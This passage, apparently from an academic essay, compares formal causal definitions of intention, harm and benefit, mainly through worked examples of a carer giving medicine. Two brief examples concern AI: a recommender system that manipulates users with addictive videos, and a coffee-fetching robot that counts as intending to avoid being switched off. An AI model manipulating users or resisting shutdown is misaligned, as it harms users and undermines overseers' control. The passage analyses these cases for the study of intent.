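The second version allows an agent to act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, but she would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. As in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an intended outcome can therefore belong to a larger set, provided that guaranteeing only part of the set would not be enough to change her choice. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs her 5,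 so that giving is worth 7. Keeping the money is worth 4 if one benefit is guaranteed and 8 if two are, so guaranteeing any two would lead her to keep it. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a pair, so she intends them all. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but she doesn't intend this because it belongs to no such pair.

The third version requires a smallest set of settings as well as a smallest set of outcomes, because an agent may intentionally cause an outcome in some settings but not in others. Suppose a spy in an enemy navy sends signals to steer its submarines into minefields, which may lie to the east or to the west. He intentionally causes the submarines to go east in the settings where the mines are in the east, and west where they are in the west. In some settings his signal doesn't arrive and the submarines choose a direction at random. If they then sail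 into the mines, the spy gets what he wanted, but he did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever he sent.

### The formal definition

The formal version needs a way to fix an outcome in some settings and leave it alone in others, which Ward and colleagues call a contextual intervention. Let $f^Y$ be the equation for a variable $Y$, $\mathbf{pa}^Y$ the values of the variables with arrows into $Y$, and $W^Y$ a set of settings. If $\mathcal{I}^Y$ is the equation that an ordinary intervention would put in place of $f^Y$, the contextual intervention is

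$$\mathcal{I}^Y_{W^Y}(\mathbf{pa}^Y,t)=\begin{cases}\mathcal{I}^Y(\mathbf{pa}^Y) & \text{if } t\in W^Y,\\ f^Y(\mathbf{pa}^Y) & \text{if } t\notin W^Y.\end{cases}$$

It works like a guarantee that applies only if certain facts hold, whether or not anybody knows that they do.

Now suppose that an agent follows the policy $\pi$, and read the influence model as her subjective model. She intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables $\mathbf{O}$ in setting $t$ if three conditions hold:

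1. There is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that contains $\mathbf{O}$, and for each $Y$ in it a set of settings $W^Y$. The setting $t$ belongs to $W^O$ for every $O$ in $\mathbf{O}$.
2. There is an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ in the reference set such that
$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U\in\mathbf{U}}U\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{U\in\mathbf{U}}U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}}\Big],$$
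where $\mathbf{W}$ collects the sets $W^Y$.
3. Both $\mathbf{Y}$ and every $W^Y$ are minimal, so that the inequality fails if we remove any variables or settings.

The first condition allows the outcome to be one of several reasons for the agent's choice. Each variable has its own set of settings because one dose might relieve Ben's pain in some settings and bring down his fever in others. The second condition compares what the agent expects from her actual policy, on the left, with what she would expect from the alternative if each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ took, in its own settings, the value it would have had under $\pi$, on the right. If the right side is at least as large, getting those values in those settings was enough to explain her choice. The third condition excludes byproducts and lucky accidents.

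### The verdict on Ana

Giving Ben the medicine is worth 8 to Ana. The table shows what waiting would be worth to her if, in certain settings only, we fixed his recovery at the value it would have had after a dose.

| Settings in which the result is fixed | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Recovers anyway | 3 |
| Fails to recover anyway | 3 |
| Cured by the medicine | 9 |
| All four types | 9 |

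Fixing the result for the type that the medicine cures raises the value of waiting from 3 to 9, which is more than 8. Fixing it for the other types adds nothing, so the minimal set contains only the type that the medicine cures. If the medicine cures Ben, Ana intentionally causes his recovery. If he would have recovered anyway, she doesn't, even though she wanted him to recover and he did.

"Intentionally causes" therefore applies only when the outcome occurs, as "cures" does. To find out what Ana was aiming at when she picked up the bottle, we can ask whether she intentionally causes his recovery in any setting she considers possible. There is such a setting, so we can say that she intends his recovery. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends to affect a variable in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, then there is some outcome of that variable that the agent intentionally causes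 in at least one setting the agent considers possible.

The test does not require a separate step to show that she wants him well. Suppose she thought the medicine had a 5 per cent chance of harming him. Fixing his illness in that setting would only make waiting less attractive, so the minimal set would leave that setting out, and she would not intentionally cause the harm.

Under the new definition, the carer who leaves the medicine in the cupboard still passes the test only if the model has a separate variable for effort. The search is also longer, because four settings give sixteen sets to check for each variable, and each further setting doubles that number.

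### Two objections to choosing the best value

Ward and colleagues make two objections to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second step. Under that step, an agent may count as intending an outcome it cannot influence, and may not count as intending the outcome that moved it to act.

Their example is a system that recommends videos and gets utility 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Each user prefers comedy or drama with equal probability, and the system knows which. It can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. Users watch what they prefer and anything addictive. The system therefore has two best policies, a helpful one that matches the user's taste and a manipulative one that always shows addictive videos. Now suppose that some users fall asleep with the app running. This is the best result for the system, but the system can't bring it about.

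Suppose a fifth of users fall asleep, and a sleeping user is worth 5. The rest are split evenly between comedy and drama, and each is worth 1 if they watch. The manipulative policy is then worth 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, and a policy of showing all users the genre they dislike is worth 1. If we fix viewing at what it would be under the manipulative policy, the second policy is also worth 1.8, so the system intends to affect viewing. But the best value of viewing that the system considers possible is that of a sleeping user. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends that value and not ordinary watching, although only ordinary watching gave it a reason to choose the policy.

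Under the newer definition, we only need to fix viewing in the two settings where the user is awake, because sleeping users' viewing is the same under both policies. The system therefore intentionally causes its waking users to watch.

This is less of a problem for the older definition than it seems, if the modeller chooses the variables carefully. With one yes-or-no variable for whether the user falls asleep and another for whether he watches while awake, the older definition gives the right answer. Fixing sleep gives the system no reason to change policy, so it doesn't intend to affect sleep, and the best value of the other variable is the one where he watches. The problem arises when a single variable covers both a result the agent can influence and a better one it can't.

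This is often true of variables that measure benefit. For example, a man might give his nephew £100, knowing that the nephew holds a ticket for a million-pound lottery. If the variable is the nephew's money, the best value that the uncle considers possible after the gift is £1,000,100. The older definition therefore implies that he intends his nephew to have £1,000,100, while Ward and colleagues' definition implies that he intends him to have £100.

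The second objection applies even when no outcome is beyond the agent's control. The physiotherapist can influence both the stairs and the running, yet the older definition counts her as intending only the running. Ashton reports that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit this weakness, so they might be willing to change the clause.

Suppose the exercises have a 75 per cent chance of getting him up the stairs, which is worth 5 to her, and a 5 per cent chance of getting him running, which is worth 10. Otherwise nothing changes. We subtract 1 for her work in every case, so exercising is worth 3.75 + 0.5 − 1 = 3.25. Doing nothing is worth 3.75, which is more, if we fix the result in the stairs setting alone. So under the newer definition she intends him to manage the stairs but doesn't intend him to run. That is closer to how she would describe her work, and we could say she hopes he will run. If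 his running were worth 30 to her, she would intend both.

Neither objection affects the verdict on Ana, since the best result for Ben is also the one that the medicine can bring about.

The example also shows that the new definition is ambiguous. Without the sleeping users, the helpful and manipulative policies are both worth 1. If the third condition means that no smaller set may satisfy the inequality for any policy in the reference set, then the manipulative system intends nothing, because the helpful policy satisfies the inequality with nothing fixed. But Ward and colleagues conclude that the system does intend its users to watch, and their proofs compare the chosen policy with one alternative at a time. If the condition is read that way, adding an option to the reference set can never remove an intention. Ana's walk to the distant pharmacy then counts as intended to help Ben, because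 it counts as intended when compared with waiting, and adding the option of using the medicine in the cupboard can't change that.

### Errors the settings introduce

Choosing settings one by one can also give the wrong answer. Suppose Ben's illness has a common strain and a rare one, and the medicine cures both. Instead of the single probability of 0.6, Ana assigns 0.55 to the common strain and 0.05 to the rare one. Fixing Ben's recovery for the common strain alone makes waiting worth 3 + 5.5 = 8.5, which already exceeds 8, so the rare strain is in no minimal set. If Ben has the rare strain and the medicine cures him, the definition therefore implies that Ana did not intentionally cause his recovery.

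This is hard to accept, since she gave the same medicine for the same purpose. It happens because, as with multiple outcomes in the previous section, a set of settings passes when the gains outside it add up to no more than what she loses by helping. Here the rare strain contributes 0.5, and she loses 1 by helping. The verdict on a particular patient can therefore depend on how finely the modeller has divided the possibilities.

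The opposite error is worse for anyone judging a helper. Suppose Ana assigns probability 0.3 to the medicine curing Ben, 0.1 to his recovering anyway, 0.2 to his failing to recover anyway, and 0.4 to the medicine harming him. She thinks the medicine is, on balance, bad for him. But Ben's mother is watching, and her approval is worth 4 to Ana. Giving the medicine is then worth 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 and waiting is worth 5, so Ana gives it.

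Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that Ana intends to affect the approval and not the recovery, because waiting is worth 9 with the approval fixed and only 4 with the recovery fixed. Ward and colleagues' definition lets us fix the recovery only in the cases where the medicine would cure Ben. If Ana waits, he then recovers both in those cases and in the cases where the medicine would have prevented his recovery. This makes waiting worth 8, which is more than the 7 that giving the medicine is worth, so Ana intentionally causes Ben's recovery if he is a patient whom the medicine cures.

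This is defensible, because the chance of a cure did count in favour of giving the medicine, even though the chance of harm outweighed it. But it is a poor basis for saying that she meant to help him. When an action can both benefit and harm the recipient, it is worth also running the older test on the whole variable, because that test counts harms as well as benefits.

### What must be true if the agent intends the outcome

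If an agent intentionally causes an outcome in some setting, her decision is an actual cause of that outcome in her own subjective model. To see why, suppose the outcome would have been the same in that setting under the alternative policy. Then fixing the outcome there would change nothing, so we could drop the setting and still satisfy the inequality. This contradicts the minimality of the set of settings, so the outcome must differ under the alternative policy, which is the but-for condition. So Ana intentionally causes Ben's recovery only in a setting where she also causes it.

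Ward and colleagues infer that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome if every policy would lead to that outcome in the same setting. This is right when fixing a single outcome explains the agent's choice, but it can fail when two outcomes must be fixed together. Suppose Ana gives Ben a tablet that contains a painkiller, which upsets the stomach, and a second ingredient that protects it. Ben's relief is worth 10 to her, an upset stomach would be worth −10, and the effort is worth −1, so giving the tablet is worth 9 and waiting is worth 0.

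If we fix only the painkiller in Ben's blood, waiting is still worth 0, because he gets relief but also an upset stomach. If we fix only his settled stomach, waiting is still worth 0, because he gets no relief. If we fix both, waiting is worth 10. So Ana intentionally causes his stomach to be settled, although it would have been settled whatever she did. The theorem still holds, because the full definition of actual causation lets us keep the painkiller in his blood while removing the tablet, and his stomach then gets upset. But the theorem does not, in general, rule out intentionally causing an outcome that no policy can change.

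The simpler case usually applies to a helper who thinks that help is futile. Suppose Ana believes the medicine never makes a difference, and gives it to Ben only because his mother is watching. In every setting she considers possible, Ben recovers after a dose exactly when he would have recovered without one. She therefore doesn't intentionally cause his recovery, even if the medicine does cure him. She may still intend something else for him, such as the comfort of being looked after, if the model has a variable for it and she cares about it.

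Thinking that help is unlikely to work is different from thinking that it is futile. If Ana believes the medicine has a one in a hundred chance of curing Ben, and his recovery is worth 200 to her, the expected gain of 2 is more than the effort of 1. She gives him the medicine in order to cure him, and under the definition she intends his recovery.

Two further theorems concern the graph of the influence model. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from her decision to the outcome and on to one of her utility variables. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, fixing the outcome changes nothing, and if none leads from the outcome to her utility, fixing it doesn't change her utility. In both cases we can drop the outcome from the set, which contradicts minimality. When Ana cares only about the mother's approval, and that approval doesn't depend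 on whether Ben gets well, no path leads from his recovery to her utility. We can then rule out an intention to cure him without knowing any probabilities.

Conversely, for any graph with such a path, there are equations and probabilities under which the agent does intend the outcome. Let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and let her utility be high only if the last one is high. If her policy makes the first variable high and every alternative makes it low, her utility depends entirely on the outcome. A graph can therefore rule out an intention to help but can't establish one. The same criteria identify what earlier work calls an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an optimal agent would gain or lose from controlling a variable separately from her decision's other effects. Intention differs from this incentive because it concerns why this agent chose her policy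 rather than what would be useful to an optimal agent.

Ward and colleagues prove these results for models in which every variable has its own background variable, independent of the others. If Ben's type affected both his recovery and his temperature, it would have to appear as an ordinary variable in the graph, with arrows to both.

### Ashton's requirements

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, uses English and American criminal law to draw up requirements for a definition of intent. Ward and colleagues check their own definition against seven of these requirements and say it meets all but the one about side effects.

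To intend a result, an agent must foresee that her action can cause it, and the causes and probabilities that matter are the ones she believes in. The definition meets both requirements by using her subjective model. Ward and colleagues give the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so although he wanted his uncle dead, he did not intentionally kill him by running over the pedestrian.

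An intended result also need not be likely. Ashton cites an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss. If he hits his target, he intended to, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. Ward and colleagues' definition counts the hit as intended, because the small chance of a hit is his whole reason for firing. But the definition doesn't fully meet the requirement. As the rare strain of Ben's illness shows, it can fail to count an unlikely result as intended when likelier ones are enough to explain the action.

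Intent also must not depend on success. Ashton considers a bomber whose bomb fails to go off, and another to whom the police have sold a fake. Both intend what they would have intended with a working bomb. In the same way, Ana intends to cure Ben even if her tablets turn out to be counterfeit. Ward and colleagues say their definition meets this requirement because intent depends on the agent's model and not on reality. That is true if we ask whether Ana intentionally causes the recovery in at least one setting, but if we ask about the actual setting, the answer depends on whether the medicine works.

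Anyone who intends an end must also intend the necessary means to it. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, operate the machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes, since it could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed. Good motives don't change this. In an English case that Ashton cites, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court found that he intended to corrupt a public official.

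The definition is awkward for judging help, because it also counts benefits the helper wants only as a means. Suppose Ana wants Ben well only so that he can return to work and repay a loan. His recovery lies on the path to her utility, and if it were guaranteed she would not bother with the medicine. By this definition, she intends his recovery just as much as a friend who wants it for his sake. The definition distinguishes benefits the helper aims at from side effects, but it doesn't show whether she aims at them as ends or as means.

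The definition doesn't meet the requirement about side effects that the agent foresees but doesn't want. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave out Ashton's oblique intent, which covers such side effects when they are nearly certain. The legal writing that Ashton reviews makes an exception for results that the action was meant to avoid. For example, a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will badly injure the child, does not count as intending the injury.

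Someone judging help has a reason to prefer the narrower notion, because side effects can be good as well as bad. Ana might give Ben the medicine only to win his mother's approval, while expecting him to recover with probability 0.9. Under Ashton's formal definition with a threshold of 0.85, she would obliquely intend his recovery, even though she doesn't care about it. Oblique intent is better suited to judging what harm a helper knowingly accepted.

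### One decision at a time

The last requirement, commitment, is that an agent can intend the results of her future actions only if she is committed to taking them. Ward and colleagues argue that their definition satisfies this because the agent chooses a whole policy in advance. But they restrict the definition to models with a single decision variable and leave models with several to future work. The restricted definition still covers many cases in machine learning, including the choice of a policy for a long sequence of actions, which the model treats as one decision.

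If Ben needs a dose every day for a week, we have to model Ana as choosing a rule for the whole week on Monday. The rule can include stopping if he develops a rash. But the model can't represent a second decision on Wednesday, when she might reconsider the rule itself. It also can't represent a decision by Ben. If he can refuse the medicine, we have to model his refusal as a chance event with a fixed probability, which leaves out his reasons for refusing.

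## Choosing what stands for the other's benefit

We can use either definition to find which variables in Ana's model she intends to affect, but the modeller decides beforehand which variable stands for Ben's benefit. So far we have used his recovery. That is a natural choice since he is ill in bed, but the modeller could also choose how well off he is overall, or how much better off he is than he would have been without Ana. She can intend one of these without intending the others.

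### His recovery or his welfare

Suppose the medicine would make Ben sleep through his sister's wedding the next day, which he plans to attend even if he is still ill. He values his recovery at 10 and the wedding at 7. Given Ana's probabilities, his expected utility is 9 if she gives him the medicine and 3 + 7 = 10 if she waits. Ana knows this but cares only about whether he recovers, so she gives him the medicine. Under both definitions she intends his recovery, which he values, but she expects to leave him worse off by his own standards.

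We can also add a variable $W$ for Ben's own utility. Fixing $W$ gives Ana no reason to wait, because her utility doesn't depend on it, so she doesn't intend to affect his welfare. If she wanted what he wants, her utility would be $W - G$. Giving would then be worth 8 to her and waiting 10, so she would wait. A welfare variable therefore identifies a kind of well-meaning interference that a recovery variable misses, but the modeller has to know what Ben cares about and how much. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) face the same choice when they define harm in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They normally use the utility function of the person affected, but they would allow the parent's if the question is whether refusing a child ice cream harms the child.

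A causal game already contains a utility variable for Ben, and Ward and colleagues allow utility variables among the outcomes an agent can intend. However, an agent can intend only what lies on a path from her decision to her own utility. If the modeller draws Ben's utility and Ana's as separate endpoints, with arrows from his recovery to each, no path leads from his utility to hers. In that model, Ana can't intend his welfare, however devoted she is. To leave open whether she intends it, the modeller has to allow an arrow from Ben's utility to Ana's.

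The test is not useful when run on Ana's own utility. If we fix that utility at what giving would bring her, waiting is worth 8, the same as giving, so she passes. Anyone who strictly prefers what they are doing to the alternative also passes, whether they are generous or selfish, so the result is not evidence that all help is secretly selfish.

### Better off than what?

Ben's recovery and his welfare can both be high for reasons that have nothing to do with Ana. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, instead compare what happens with what would have happened under a default action $\bar g$. Let $u_B(g,t)$ be Ben's utility if Ana does $g$ and he is of type $t$. Before she acts, the expected benefit and harm of $g$ are

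$$b(g)=\sum_t \Pr(t)\,\max\{0,\;u_B(g,t)-u_B(\bar g,t)\},$$

$$h(g)=\sum_t \Pr(t)\,\max\{0,\;u_B(\bar g,t)-u_B(g,t)\}.$$

The benefit consists of the gains of the types who do better than under the default, and the harm consists of the losses of those who do worse. If we ignore the wedding, count Ben's recovery as worth 1 to him, and take waiting as the default, then on Ana's probabilities giving the medicine has an expected benefit of 0.6 and an expected harm of 0. If she gives it and he gets well, the expected benefit rises to two thirds, which is the probability that the medicine cured him.

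Benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default, here 0.9 − 0.3. Two actions can therefore have the same expected utility but do different amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way 80 per cent survive, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it. If its effect is independent of whether a patient would have survived untreated, these people make up 10 per cent of patients.

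A doctor who counts only survivors is indifferent between the treatments. Suppose another doctor subtracts expected harm from the survival rate, so she values treatment 1 at 0.8 and treatment 2 at 0.7, and chooses treatment 1. If treatment 2's harm were fixed at zero, she would value it at 0.8 too, so compared with treatment 2 she intends to avoid harming her patients. The test can detect this intention only if harm has its own variable, because both treatments have the same survival rate.

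The distinction also matters when managing another person's money. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an AI assistant manages Alice's \$80 investment and can scale it up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add \$10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variation in her return never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and may cancel the investment. It treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers her expected return.

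We can apply the intention test to the improvement itself. Let $B$ be Ben's recovery minus what his recovery would have been if Ana had waited. After a dose, $B$ is 1 if the medicine cures him, −1 if it harms him and 0 otherwise. Ana's utility is then ten times the recovery he would have had anyway, which she can't change, plus $10B - G$. If $B$ is held to the values it would take if she gave the medicine, waiting has an expected utility of 3 + 6 = 9, so she intends to improve his condition.

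For Ana, this gives the same result as his recovery did, but it improves the result for the uncle, who counted as intending his nephew to have £1,000,100 under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. The improvement is £100 whether or not the nephew's lottery ticket wins, so the same definition, applied to the improvement, implies that the uncle intends to make his nephew £100 better off, as he would say himself.

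A modeller who wants to know whether Ana meant to do Ben good overall should use a variable for his improvement net of harm. In the version where Ana thinks the medicine more likely to harm Ben than to cure him, she gives it to please his mother. If the model has separate variables for benefit and harm, fixing the benefit alone is enough to make her wait, so she counts as intending to benefit him even under the older definition. If the model has a single variable for net improvement, she doesn't count as intending that improvement.

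### Defaults and what people are owed

Any measure of improvement needs a baseline, and "doing nothing" is not always the right one. Philosophers use the example of a man who considers giving a friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, but the man hasn't harmed him, only failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues get this result by making "not giving" the default action. If the man were a shop assistant and the friend had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm the friend.

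Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if his utility ends up below the default and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in a European country where he can't. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, replace the single default with an interval from $d_h$ to $d_b$. Utility below $d_h$ can be a harm, utility above $d_b$ can be a benefit, and anything in between is neither. They define benefit as the mirror image of harm, which makes its size

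$$\max\big(0,\;u(o)-\max(d_b,\,u(o'))\big),$$

where $o$ is the actual outcome and $o'$ the outcome with which we contrast it. If several contrasts are available, the largest result counts.

Their example is a children's birthday party to which guests should bring a present costing between \$15 and \$20. If we measure the child's utility in dollars, a \$30 present benefits the child by 10 and an \$18 present provides no benefit. With "no present" as the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula would give benefits of 30 and 18.

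Either approach can give odd results for helpers. Suppose Ana is a nurse whose duty is to give Ben the medicine, and we use that duty to set the baseline. If giving the medicine is the default action, doing so is no improvement over the default. If the default utility is that of a cured patient, even a cure doesn't exceed it. On either baseline she can't benefit him by doing her job, so she can't intend to, although she may intend his recovery as much as anybody. A baseline set by what Ben is owed is therefore suitable for judging whether she did more than she had to, but not whether she had his good in mind.

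The two groups disagree about which kind of default is better. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who prescribes the standard drug is performing the default action, so she would not have harmed a patient who dies of a rare allergic reaction to it. Richens and colleagues would use "no treatment" as the default there, because the question is what the drug did to the patient. Beckers and colleagues reply that, with that default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. For the two treatments above, they take a cure as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 1 then harms the 16 per cent of patients who die after it but would have survived treatment 2, and treatment 2 harms the 20 per cent it kills.

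Richens and colleagues answer with a case in which making every possible comparison gives the wrong verdict. An officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted the rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. Beckers and colleagues' definition lets us imagine the rescue while holding fixed that the second sharpshooter didn't fire, so the officer counts as having harmed a man he could not have saved.

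Both groups accept that the person asking the question has to choose the baseline. A default action is a useful baseline for judging a helper's intention because it can also serve as the reference set. If we ask whether Ana gave the medicine "rather than waiting" in order to make Ben better off "than if she had waited", waiting is both the reference set and the baseline. The gain from fixing the net improvement is then the difference she expects to make for him, multiplied by how much she cares about it.

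A default action needs more care when someone else is ready to help. Suppose a neighbour will give Ben the same medicine if Ana doesn't. Ana's dose then leaves him no better off than if she had waited. We may still want to say that it benefited him, and we can if we hold fixed that the neighbour did nothing. Beckers and colleagues treat harm this way in the case of a man whose heart attack kills him a moment before a cannonball would have. But Ana's intention depends on whether she knows about the neighbour. If she knows and gives the medicine anyway, fixing Ben's recovery doesn't change her choice, so she has some other reason, such as sparing the neighbour the trouble.

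### How finely to divide the outcome

After choosing a measure of benefit, the modeller still has to decide how many variables to use to represent the story. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show why this choice matters with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, which rejoins the main track before reaching the five. A man is standing on the side track, and hitting him will stop the trolley.

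Suppose each life is worth 10 to the person at the lever, and pulling it subtracts 1. Pulling is then worth 50 − 1 = 49. The table gives the value of not pulling when we set one variable to the value it would have if the person pulled the lever.

| Variable fixed | Value of leaving the lever alone |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Whether the trolley hits the man | 50 |
| Whether the man dies | 0 |
| Whether the trolley stops in time | 60 |

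The person who pulls the lever therefore intends to hit the man and to stop the trolley, but does not intend to kill the man. If we remove the variable for the collision, so that the trolley simply stops if the man dies, then holding his death fixed also saves the five. Leaving the lever alone is then worth 50, and the death is intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this coarser model is right for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. The variables should match the distinctions the helper draws, and the modeller may have to ask what those are.

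Another example concerns a student deciding whether to study. Studying has a value of −1 to her, but it leads to good grades, worth 10, which lead to a job, worth another 10, so studying is worth 19 in total. If good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20, so she would have no reason to study. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10, so she would still study. The set containing both outcomes is not minimal, because guaranteeing the grades alone is enough to remove her reason to study. The student therefore intends to get good grades but doesn't intend to get the job, although she wants it just as much.

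The same thing happens with a tutor who works on a pupil's behalf and values the pupil's grades and job at 10 each. She counts as intending the grades but not the job, even though the job may be the greater benefit to the pupil. Strangely, if she didn't value the grades for themselves, she would count as intending the job, because fixing it would then be enough to make her stop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, and attaching the value of 10 to that instead of to the grades. Fixing both the job and the accomplishment makes not studying worth 20, while fixing either alone makes it worth 10, so both count as intended, and so do the grades. When a benefit lies at the end of a causal chain, it is worth checking whether the helper also values an earlier link for its own sake and, if she does, giving that value its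 own variable.

The verdict depends on the values each variable can take as well as on the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her from a river. If the model has only "rescue" and "no rescue", Veronica hasn't harmed Betty, because the only alternative was drowning. If it also has a rescue that leaves the arm intact, the answer depends on the default. Veronica harmed Betty if the default is that Betty is unhurt, but not if the default is that she drowns. Beckers and colleagues find the second default defensible because getting out alive was presumably all that mattered to Betty.

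### Benefit as an end, a means or a side effect

Helpers often get something out of helping. Suppose Ana receives a fee for giving Ben the medicine, and her only alternative is to wait. The table shows her choice as we vary the fee and how much she values his recovery. Each "fixed" column gives the value of waiting when we set the outcomes named in that column to what they would be if she gave the medicine. In the last row, she doesn't care about the recovery itself, and the fee is paid only if he recovers.

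| Recovery worth | Fee worth | Giving | Waiting | Recovery fixed | Fee fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6, for giving | 14 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| 1 | 6, for giving | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.5, for giving | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 10, on recovery | 8 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In the first row, Ana intends both the recovery and the fee, just as she earlier intended his recovery and his mother's approval. Taking money for help doesn't count against her. She would still give the medicine without the fee, since giving would be worth 8 and waiting 3.

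In the second row, fixing the fee is enough, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition she intends only the fee, and Ben's recovery is a side effect. She expects his recovery with probability 0.9 and is mildly pleased about it, but its expected gain of 0.6 wouldn't by itself justify her effort.

Ward and colleagues' definition is less clear-cut here, because it lets us guarantee the fee for only some types of patient. Suppose we guarantee the fee if the medicine would cure Ben or he would recover anyway, and also guarantee his recovery if the medicine would cure him. Waiting is then worth 0.3 + 5.4 + 0.6 = 6.3, which is more than 5.9, and we can't drop any part of the guarantee. Ana therefore counts as intentionally causing the recovery of a patient whom the medicine cures. This seems to be an accident of how the values add up across settings, and the older test describes her better.

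Only the fee changes between the second row and the third. It is now so small that Ana needs both reasons to act, and fixing either one would make her wait. She therefore intends both the recovery and the fee. So paying more to a helper who cares only a little about the recipient can remove her intention to benefit him without changing how much she cares. Finding that a well-paid helper doesn't intend the recipient's benefit is therefore weak evidence that she is indifferent to him.

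In the last row, Ana intends Ben's recovery but wants it only as a means, as she did when he owed her money. The test doesn't reveal this, but we can show it by guaranteeing her fee whether or not Ben recovers. Giving is then worth 9 to her and waiting 10, so she waits. A friend who values his recovery at 10 would still give with the same guarantee, since giving would be worth 18 to her and waiting 13.

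This suggests a second test after the first, which guarantees the helper everything she stands to gain from the recipient's benefit, leaves the benefit itself alone, and checks whether she still helps. Those gains can be hard to list. Ana might give Ben the medicine because his coughing keeps her awake, and if the model has no variable for her sleep, the test would wrongly indicate that she helps Ben for his own sake.

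Using Ben's welfare as the benefit variable helps only in some cases. If the fee depends on a doctor's certificate of recovery, Ben's welfare has no influence on Ana's utility, so she doesn't intend it. But if the fee depends on how satisfied Ben is, his welfare is a means to the fee, so Ana does intend it.

### Giving weight to the recipient's reward

Psychologists have a more direct way to describe the friend. On the utility-adoption account, which Powell (2022) and Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues (2025) developed to explain how children understand helping, a helper makes the recipient's utility part of her own. In its simplest form,

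$$U_{\text{helper}}=\chi\,U_{\text{recipient}}-\text{cost}.$$

If the weight $\chi$ is positive, she gains when the recipient gains and will sometimes give up something of her own to help him. If it is negative, she gains when he loses. When Ben's recovery is worth 1 to him and 10 to Ana, her $\chi$ is 10.

The weight $\chi$ describes what Ana cares about, whereas the causal tests concern why she acted as she did, so their results can differ. In the second row of the table, she doesn't intend Ben's recovery even though her $\chi$ is 1, and in the last row she intends it even though her $\chi$ is zero. The weight is the relevant measure for predicting whether a helper will still help when the fee stops. The causal tests are for judging whether the recipient's good was a reason for a particular act.

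In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026) built the account into a computer model and compared it with people's judgements. They also argue that the account is incomplete, because judging whether someone helped requires knowing what difference she made. A small child, for example, may intend to help with the shopping but only slow it down.

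Their participants watched short animations of two agents on a grid. Red tries to reach a star before time runs out. Blue can push or pull boxes, which Red can't, and may move a box only once. Red wants only the star, so the participants didn't have to choose which variable stands for its benefit, whereas a judge of Ana does. Blue's reward is Red's estimated reward multiplied by $\chi$, minus a penalty for Blue's own moves, with $\chi = 1$ for a helper and $\chi = -1$ for a hinderer.

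The model of the judge has two parts. One infers Blue's $\chi$ from its moves, by working out how likely those moves would be for a helper and for a hinderer. The other removes Blue from the grid, simulates Red's path 1,000 times, and counts how often the result would have been different. This amounts to a default action of not being there at all. The model then predicts responsibility as a weighted sum:

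$$\text{Responsibility}=\alpha+\beta_1\cdot\text{Intention}+\beta_2\cdot\text{Counterfactual}.$$

In the first experiment, 200 people watched 30 animations in which Red plans as if Blue had no intentions, and Blue expects this. Separate groups of 50 judged what Blue intended, whether Red would have succeeded without Blue, how much effort Blue made, and how responsible Blue was for the result. The second experiment had 150 participants, 24 animations and no question about effort. In these animations, Red tries to work out what Blue wants, and Blue takes this into account. Wu and colleagues predicted the responsibility judgements from the other groups' average answers. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and the average responsibility judgement.

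| Prediction based on | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and difference made | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention alone | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Difference made alone | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Effort and difference made | 0.74 | – |
| Visible features, such as numbers of steps | 0.65 | 0.50 |

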